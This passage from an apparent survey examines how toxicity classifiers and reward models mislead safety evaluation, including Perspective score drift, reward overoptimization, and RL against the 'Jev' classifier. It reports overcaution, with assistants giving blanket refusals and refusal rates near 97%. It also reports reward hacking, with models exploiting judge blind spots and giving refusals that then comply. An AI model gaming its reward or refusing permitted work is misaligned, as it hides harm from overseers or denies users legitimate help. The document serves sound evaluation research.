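High scores should become less trustworthy as toxic text gets rarer, for the same reason that most of what the second classifier flagged in the filter example was harmless. Gehman and colleagues read Perspective's scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated them, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw calibrated them on data in which half the texts were toxic. On such data, a text that scores 0.75 is 75% likely to be toxic. If only 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, the same evidence makes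 an output about 3% likely to be toxic.

The high scores that remained therefore overstated the remaining harm, whereas a winner's curse would have made the filtered model look safer than it was. Developers could no longer use the score to guide further work. A developer who kept filtering until the last high scores disappeared would mostly be removing harmless text, much of it about gay or Muslim people. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering the score further would reduce toxicity as people judge it, or only make the side effects worse.

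The human ratings are less informative about toxicity that Perspective missed. Only about 105 of the 300 continuations per version came from the lowest quarter of the Perspective scale. If 1% of those were toxic, the raters would have seen about one toxic example per version. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective misses some toxic text, especially hate speech that depends on background knowledge.

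The raters also used a slightly adapted version of Perspective's labelling instructions. Their ratings can show where the classifier misapplied Perspective's definition of toxicity, but not whether that definition, which leaves out false medical information, for example, is a good one. Even with shared instructions, the raters often disagreed, for instance about sarcasm, news reports of violence and quotations of offensive remarks. Their agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

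More ratings would help, but in a survey during the work, 62% of the raters said that rating toxic text harmed their well-being more than similar tasks without it. Partly to protect the raters, Welbl and colleagues had limited high-scoring continuations to 30% of the sample.

### Costs that the toxicity score did not show

Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, its loss (which is higher when a model gives less probability to the words that come next) was about as high as that of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of how well a model uses distant context, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

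Some of the damage is unsurprising, since a model trained on no toxic text should predict such text badly. The loss rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic, but it also rose by 7% on those least likely to be toxic. Raters still found the filtered models' continuations nearly as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before.

The damage was also uneven across groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but filtering raised its loss more on sentences about female actors. Of the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Loss also rose more on African-American English, which the original model already predicted poorly, than on White-aligned English.

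Perspective's errors probably explain part of the dialect gap. It scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones, so a filter based on it tends to remove more African-American English. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering training data with Perspective could have this effect. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced similar harm to misleading correlations in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers.

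Classifiers can also be biased against particular languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that Perspective gives German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages. On average, moderators relying on it would act on four times as many German tweets as they would if the same tweets were translated into English. A training filter with one threshold for every language would presumably remove too much German text.

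An output filter's bias is harder to detect, because the loss hardly registers it. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter still lets through a fraction ε of the texts it objects to, the loss per token on a document of n tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n.

Suppose a filter rejects all but one in 100 million texts that mention a female actor. On a 500-token document about a female actor, the loss per token rises by at most 0.04, even though the system would almost never produce that document. A large increase in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't rule bias out.

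### Scores that changed while the text stayed the same

All these comparisons depend on Perspective giving the same text the same score each time. Its scores changed over the years because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, often without announcing it, and users couldn't keep using an older version. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old texts with Perspective.

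When the RealToxicityPrompts data was rescored in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had originally scored 0.75 or higher, only 5,228 still did. Many of the prompts that no longer counted as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", while the prompts whose scores rose most tended to contain slurs. Jigsaw may well have made the classifier more accurate, but even then the old and new scores can't be compared.

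Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models from HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM had been running for only about six months, but on its main toxicity measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, 13 models received a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic, even though its outputs were the same.

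The same problem affected research on reducing toxicity. For UDDIA, a method published a few months before the rescoring, the average highest toxicity score among 25 continuations dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% solely because the scorer had changed. A developer comparing the two figures might have credited a new intervention with the drop of nearly ten points. UDDIA's published comparison had taken the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the others than it had before.

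Rescoring only the new outputs isn't enough either. Researchers often kept the original labels for the prompts, so their "toxic" group still included thousands of prompts that the newer classifier rated harmless. This made models look less toxic than they did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too.

Welbl and colleagues copied their GPT-2 figures from the 2020 paper. They reported a sixfold improvement over the best earlier result on toxic prompts, from 49% to 8%, but those scores were produced at different dates, so changes in Perspective could explain some of the improvement. The fall from 87% to 8% is more reliable because both figures come from their own study.

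Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the generated texts with the date of scoring, and to rescore everything before comparing methods. Researchers will soon be unable to rescore texts with Perspective. The service is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

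From January, nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for a new model's outputs, so new models can't be compared directly with the published figures. Researchers can still have people or another classifier rate old outputs, but only if they saved the outputs as well as the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will be able to compare a new scorer with Perspective on those texts. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated classifiers whose public weights let anyone rerun the same version.

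## Reward models checked against a second reward model

Human ratings are slow to collect, and toxic text is unpleasant to rate. A faster check is to train a second scorer on human judgments that were not in the first scorer's training data, and use it only for measurement. For reward models, this kind of check goes back to two experiments from 2022.

### From human choices to a reward

To train a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. The reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to predict these choices. If it gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

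1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

Developers then optimize a language model against the score, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. For each response the new model writes, they take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that response has become, then average these values. An unchanged model has a KL of zero. A model that wrote only the best-scoring 1% of the original's responses, in their original proportions, would have a KL of log 100, about 4.6. Developers often subtract a small multiple of the KL from the reward to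 keep the model from drifting too far.

### Splitting the comparisons in half

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes assistants that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' choices. For helpfulness, the workers asked the model for help and picked the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two.

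Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized the assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other, because asking crowdworkers to compare every version would have been slow and expensive. They repeated this with seven sizes of assistant and reward model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The two scores agreed closely at first but began to diverge after about 150,000 training samples, with the reward model used for training giving the higher score. The assistant had started to exploit errors in that model that the other reward model didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust, and assistants trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest one.

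For much of the training, the score rose in proportion to the square root of the KL. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because, when a model has changed only slightly, its reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while its KL grows with the square of that size.

They also warn that the two reward models may fail in the same way, so agreement between them doesn't prove that an improvement is real. Both learned from the same group of workers, who did little fact-checking and often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Splitting the data can't reveal a mistake of that kind, because it is in both halves. (A later section covers the evidence on shared errors.)

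When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the final assistants, the improvement was clearly smaller than the reward model's scores had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the assistants. When Bai and colleagues used the reward model to score the workers' own conversations, its predictions came closer to the workers' choices. A gap between a score and human judgment can therefore have causes other than too much optimization.

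The clearest safety failure came from an earlier stage of the project. Many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to any sensitive question, for example recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the training data, and a flat refusal was enough for a very high score. The workers had always picked the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

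### A large model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of new human labels. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any number of responses, they could track the gold score throughout the optimization.

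They write d for the square root of the KL. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score rises above its starting value by

d (α − β d),

and for reinforcement learning by

d (α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization offsets that rise. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

In best-of-n sampling, the KL follows from n alone. Rank the model's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. Best-of-n returns that response n·u^(n−1) times as often as the model would have written it. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses gives

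KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and otherwise it is an upper limit.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but the curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found.

| Candidates (n) | KL | d | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
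| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, or about 150 candidates. At 60,000 candidates, a third of the real gain is gone, even though the proxy score is more than 50% higher than it was at 150. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop adding candidates. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates.

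The smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. With 100 candidates, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between its scores and what people want. They add that the results might not carry over to human judgment, because reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people.

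Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the starting model than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, so KL can't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimized. The two methods looked much more alike when their gold scores were plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Penalizing KL during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

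### Shrinkage and reversal

In the table, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and later it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the slower rise mainly to noise, the regressional effect described in the first section. In the example, noise alone would leave five sixths of the apparent gain at every n.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't make the gold score fall, because it only shrinks the gain by a fixed fraction. A falling gold score therefore shows that the optimization has found responses that the proxy scores far too high. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

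A reversal can still happen with normal distributions if the errors depend on quality. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses questions with a right answer and finds that drawing more candidates can do harm when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is right two times in three, but one that scores 4 is right only 14% of the time. As the developer draws more candidates, the top-scoring one more often falls in the high range where most answers are wrong.

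Independent errors can also undo a gain if some of them are enormous. The first section described this result for selection above a threshold, and Kwa and colleagues prove a similar one for training with a KL penalty. If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward without limit by very rarely producing a vastly overrated response, while its KL stays close to zero and its true quality hardly changes. They searched for such responses in the Starling reward model, but a model that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL of more than 13.

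If a gain has only shrunk, more optimization still helps, and the developer just has to report a smaller number. If it has reversed, the developer has to go back to an earlier version or repair the scorer, for example by collecting new comparisons of the optimized model's own responses and retraining the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by β·d·log k but would not change the α term, so the shrinkage from noise would stay the same. Bai and colleagues retrained roughly every week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred an assistant trained partly on the newer comparisons to one trained only on the oldest.

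### Where the errors lie

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce only five outputs, and two proxies score them.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
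| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs and badly overrates two rare ones. Proxy B is nearly right about everything except the most common output, which is worthless. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| Candidates (n) | Score by proxy A | True reward using A | Score by proxy B | True reward using B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
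| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Selecting from 8 candidates with proxy A more than doubles the true reward, but selecting from 100 does slightly worse than no selection. When there are few candidates, the winner is usually c, the best output, but a large pool nearly always contains e, which A scores higher than c.

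Ordinary validation would miss this. On random pairs of different outputs sampled from the model, proxy A ranks 94% correctly, because d and e rarely come up. Proxy B would fail the same test, ranking only 21% correctly.

The example also shows that limiting KL does not guarantee safety. Using proxy B to choose between two candidates keeps the KL below 0.2 but still removes over 40% of the true reward, because the error in proxy B affects something the model already does half the time.

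### Newer reward models

Accuracy is also a weak guide with real reward models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten versions of a reward model with 8 billion parameters, corrupting a different share of the labels for each. Each version served as the gold model for the other nine. More accurate proxies generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but proxies of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

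Many developers now use language models that compare two responses and give a verdict in words. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested such judges on story writing, a task unrelated to safety. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The researchers trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some reasoned in writing before deciding, and others answered at once. Each judge then compared pairs of new stories from a model in training, and that model learned to write more like the preferred story.

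At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered immediately, but those immediate judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating peaked at 803 on the Elo scale and then fell to 501. On the usual version of that scale, this gap means the gold model would prefer the earlier writer's story about 85% of the time. The final rating was also below the 542 of a writer trained with an untrained version of the same judge, although the trained judge had agreed with 83% of the gold model's verdicts on human-written stories and the untrained one with 60%.

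This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. Like the quick judges, the gold model answered immediately, and it came from the same model family as the judges. Some of the quick judges' advantage could therefore come from errors they share with the gold model. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

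Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to find out how much optimization a given amount of comparison data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

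This peak rose in a straight line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That is slow growth, since using 500 times as many comparisons raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues made the labels noisy enough to change a third of them. Their theory explains it with a limit on the true gain,

σ √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

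where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, and the developer risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL, which in best-of-n sampling means about ten times as many candidates. The rule doesn't tell a developer where the peak is for a particular proxy. Aouad and colleagues located it with the gold model, which has no equivalent in practice except more human ratings.

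Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the gain from human ratings before any optimization. They use summaries, translations and stories that several people have rated. For mild optimization, they prove that the human-rated gain is approximately

A √KL + B · KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula above, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A depends on how closely the proxy follows the human ratings, and B depends mostly on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are. Choi and colleagues estimated both from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone. But they tested forecasts only up to a KL of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 from choosing the better of two responses. When they trained a model, the gain measured by another reward model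 was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons deteriorate similarly at high KL.

A common remedy for best-of-n is to rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning such methods to stop at the point where true reward begins to fall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn images and instructions into actions, using a scorer that rated both safety and task success. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen action was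 more often one that the scorer had overrated. At 75 candidates, soft selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

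## Reinforcement learning against a safety classifier

A developer can use an existing safety classifier's verdicts as the reward, instead of training a reward model on human comparisons as in the previous section. This costs far less, but the chat model can learn to exploit the classifier's errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models this way, then used held-out classifiers, public benchmarks and human raters to find where harm remained.

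### Jev and its blind spot

Lee and colleagues' main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev takes a situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer rather than writing text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and TypeSafe has not published its architecture or training data. Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm. They used 1 − p as the reward, where p is the probability that the answer is yes.

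Developers often accept a cheap judge's verdict only when it is confident and send the other cases to a stronger, more expensive judge. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, so Jev confidently passes a response as safe when p is below 0.07. Jev's blind spot is the set of harmful responses that it passes this way, which the stronger judge never sees.

Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on responses that people had labelled. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) but never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors made responses look safer than they were. A threshold of 0.99 would have reduced the confident misses to 1.9%, but 63% of all responses would have gone to the stronger judge, up from 19%.

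The two chat models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each of 300 training steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and training raised the probability of responses that scored above the average of the eight responses to the same prompt. About 40% of the prompts asked for something harmful. On the rest, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, so refusing everything was a poor strategy.

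Two held-out classifiers rated the responses without affecting the reward. The main one was Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Lee and colleagues counted only responses labeled "unsafe" as harmful, because "controversial" covers text whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. The second was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI.

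### The share and the amount of passed harm

Suppose training removes every harmful response except those in the blind spot. Jev then confidently passes 100% of the remaining harm, even though the model has become much safer. The same 100% could also describe a model that has learned to write more of the harm that Jev misses. To distinguish these cases, Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities:

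share = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all harmful responses

amount = harmful responses that Jev confidently passes / all responses to harmful prompts

The amount of missed harm equals its share of all harm multiplied by the overall harm rate. If the share rises while the amount falls, training has removed the harm the classifier detects faster than the harm it misses. If the amount rises, the model is producing more harm that the classifier misses.

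The table shows how these figures changed between the first 50 steps and the second half of training in four Llama runs, according to Qwen3Guard. The yes/no reward came from the same judge but was 1 when p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Harm rate | Share passed | Amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
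| Yes/no, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes/no, second run | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the first run, the harm that Jev confidently passed fell by nearly two thirds, while the rest fell by nearly three quarters. Because the confidently passed harm fell by less, its share of the total rose.

Lee and colleagues trained 11 models with Jev's probability as the reward. The runs covered both chat models, two versions of Jev and several training settings, and some added a reward for helpfulness. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11, significantly in seven, but the share rose in nine. Measured with gpt-oss, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

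With the yes/no reward, the amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 points. The overall harm rate still fell. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a benchmark of 300 harmful requests, also fell, from 28.7% for the original Llama model to 16.3% and 16.7% after training. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have accepted this reward. On another benchmark, StrongREJECT, the harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022, an increase that is easy to dismiss as noise.

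The HarmBench improvement may well be real, since the benchmark measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, whether or not Jev could detect the resulting outputs. The amount of harmful output that Jev misses matters most to a developer who also uses Jev to filter or monitor the deployed model, because when Jev is the filter, most of the harm that reaches users would come from outputs it can't detect.

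HarmBench results also depended heavily on the checkpoint. In the second probability run, attack success was 3.3% after 100 steps, 1.3% after 200 and 15.3% after 300. The last figure is close to the final yes/no results. These differences are too large to be chance on 300 requests, so the checkpoints really differed. A developer who picked the best one would still need to measure its attack success on new requests.

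### Why the form of the reward might matter

Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response only with the others to the same prompt. The size and direction of the update depend on

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes no reward signal. This happens often with yes/no rewards. If each of the eight responses in a group has a 1% chance of failing, all eight pass 92% of the time. In the yes/no runs, all eight rewards were equal in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% in the two main probability runs on Llama.

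Lee and colleagues add that the yes/no reward gave the remaining groups an oversized signal, because their rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with only 0.06 when the reward was the probability. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this difference should mostly cancel. For example, seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 lead to the same update as seven rewards of 0.95 and one of 0.80.

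That division suggests another explanation, which the study didn't test. Suppose seven of the eight responses are refusals with a p of 0.01, and the eighth is a harmful response with a p of 0.06. Jev passes all eight, so the yes/no reward is 1 for each and the model learns nothing. The probability reward is 0.99 for the refusals and 0.94 for the harmful response, and after the division, the harmful response receives as strong a penalty as if Jev had flagged it. The probability reward can therefore reduce harm even inside the blind spot, if Jev's p is slightly higher for harmful responses than for refusals.

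The evidence that the yes/no form caused the increase comes from two runs of one model. Lee and colleagues also used yes/no verdicts from a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The amount of harm that Jev would have passed then rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant. They did not try Jev's yes/no reward on Qwen, or a reward with three or five levels.

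Studies of other tasks disagree about whether a yes/no reward works better than a graded one. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared rewards from the same judge on arithmetic and coding, with one training run for each. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points with the yes/no verdict, 9.0 with the probability and 13.3 with the logarithm of the probability. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that a yes/no reward worked better for factual errors. Their reward was 1 only if a verifier found nothing in the response that contradicted the documents it had retrieved. When the same verifier instead rated responses from 0 to 10, the model exploited its preference for certain styles. Their yes/no reward was strict about any error, whereas Lee and colleagues gave full marks to a response that Jev considered 49% likely to be harmful. A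 stricter cutoff might have improved Lee and colleagues' yes/no reward.

Models can exploit a judge even when the reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used this reward to train small models on school arithmetic. With one judge, the share of held-out answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

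A developer also cannot predict the outcome by testing the judge alone. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that the first weakness a model exploits depends on how often the judge accepts a faulty pattern and how often the model produces it. The two rates together identified the first weakness in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, but the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six.

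Lee and colleagues saw signs of such a weakness when they replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and kept the probability reward. Passed harm hardly changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs according to gpt-oss's. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who used it as the only held-out classifier would have missed the problem.

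### What the human raters found

The held-out classifiers make mistakes too, so two people rated 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled controversial or unsafe. Only eight of the 60 (13.3%, 95% interval 5% to 23%) received a final label of harmful, including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges' estimates of how much harm Jev confidently passed were seven to nine times too high.

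In the second half of these two runs, Qwen3Guard measured passed harm at 1.0% and 1.1%. Dividing these figures by nine gives about 0.12%. The raters also found two harmful responses among 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed. Because such responses are far more common than the ones Qwen3Guard flagged, Lee and colleagues estimate that 0.1% of them are harmful, which would roughly double the hidden harm. Each estimate depends on two harmful responses.

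The raters often disagreed about what was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is chance level. When they disagreed, one designated rater's label counted, and 13.3% of the 60 flagged responses were counted as harmful. That share would have been 33.3% if a harmful label from either rater had been enough, and zero if both had been required. Much of the apparent blind spot may therefore be borderline cases.

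This correction applies only to the level of passed harm late in training, not to how that level changed. In one of the two rated runs, Qwen3Guard measured a fall from 1.69% to 1.04%. If 5% of the responses it flagged were truly harmful at the start of the run and 11% at the end, the true level would have risen from 0.08% to 0.11%. Ratings of early responses would have shown whether this happened.

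Nobody rated responses from the yes/no runs, so the finding that harm moved into the blind spot rests on the classifiers alone. If the same ninefold overstatement applied there, the increase of about 1.5 points would shrink to less than 0.2. Lee and colleagues later split the prompts by subject and found a significant increase only for medical prompts (5.2 points) and mental-health prompts (6.7 points). gpt-oss's labels showed no significant change on those prompts. Jev may be weak on health advice, or Qwen3Guard may label it unsafe too often. Only 34 of the 200 rated responses were on health, too few to decide between these explanations.

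### Helpfulness and refusals

A model can easily satisfy a safety classifier by refusing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training a small model with a reward of 1 for every response that Qwen3Guard labelled safe. Two held-out judges rated 99.7% and 100% of the trained model's responses as safe, but its refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, which brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%. One judge rated 98.1% of responses as safe and the other 86.5%. Both ratings were much higher than the original model's, but the share of responses not rated safe was about seven times as high with the second judge as with the first.

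Lee and colleagues penalised refusals of harmless prompts from the start, but the basic version did not reward good answers. The table gives results for the final checkpoints, with a slash between the two runs. The refusal column covers OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows how often gpt-oss preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary instructions, so 50% would mean no change.

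| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | |
| Llama, probability | 4.0% / 15.3% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 22.7% / 34.1% |
| Llama, yes/no | 16.3% / 16.7% | 9.0% / 24.0% | 27.5% / 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 59.4% / 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | |
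| Qwen, probability | 5.3% / 4.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 16.8% / 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 46.5% |

With the probability reward alone, both models gave much worse answers to ordinary instructions. Llama's average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. Adding Jev's helpfulness rating to the reward on harmless prompts made Llama's answers better than the original model's and Qwen's only slightly worse. No person checked these preferences.

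Qwen's safety gains came with many more refusals. In one run it refused over three quarters of the harmless borderline prompts, so part of its low HarmBench figure may come from refusing more often in general rather than recognising harm better. The Llama runs with the helpfulness reward had the lowest attack success, but one of them also refused far more harmless prompts than the original model.

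During training, Lee and colleagues also tried sending gpt-4o-mini the responses that Jev was uncertain about. On Llama, this raised refusals of harmless borderline prompts to 49.7% and 39.3% without a clear gain in safety. In the rated sample, gpt-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful responses in the uncertain range, but also 58% of the harmless ones. A second judge used this way never receives the responses that Jev confidently passes. It might not help even if it did, because Rao (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that language-model judges are mostly wrong in the same places as Jev.

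### When the judge changes version

TypeSafe releases new versions of Jev, and a developer who has checked one version can't assume that the next has the same blind spot. Lee and colleagues propose four stages of checks:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the questions and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the judge's confident verdicts are correct on a small labelled set.
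2. Test the judge on human-labelled responses to learn which way its confident errors go.
3. Train a model with the judge as the reward and track the amount of passed harm with two held-out classifiers. A significant fall passes, and a significant rise means that the developer needs another judge or another form of reward.
4. If the change is not significant, or if the second classifier shows a significant rise, have people rate a sample of the responses that the judge confidently passed.

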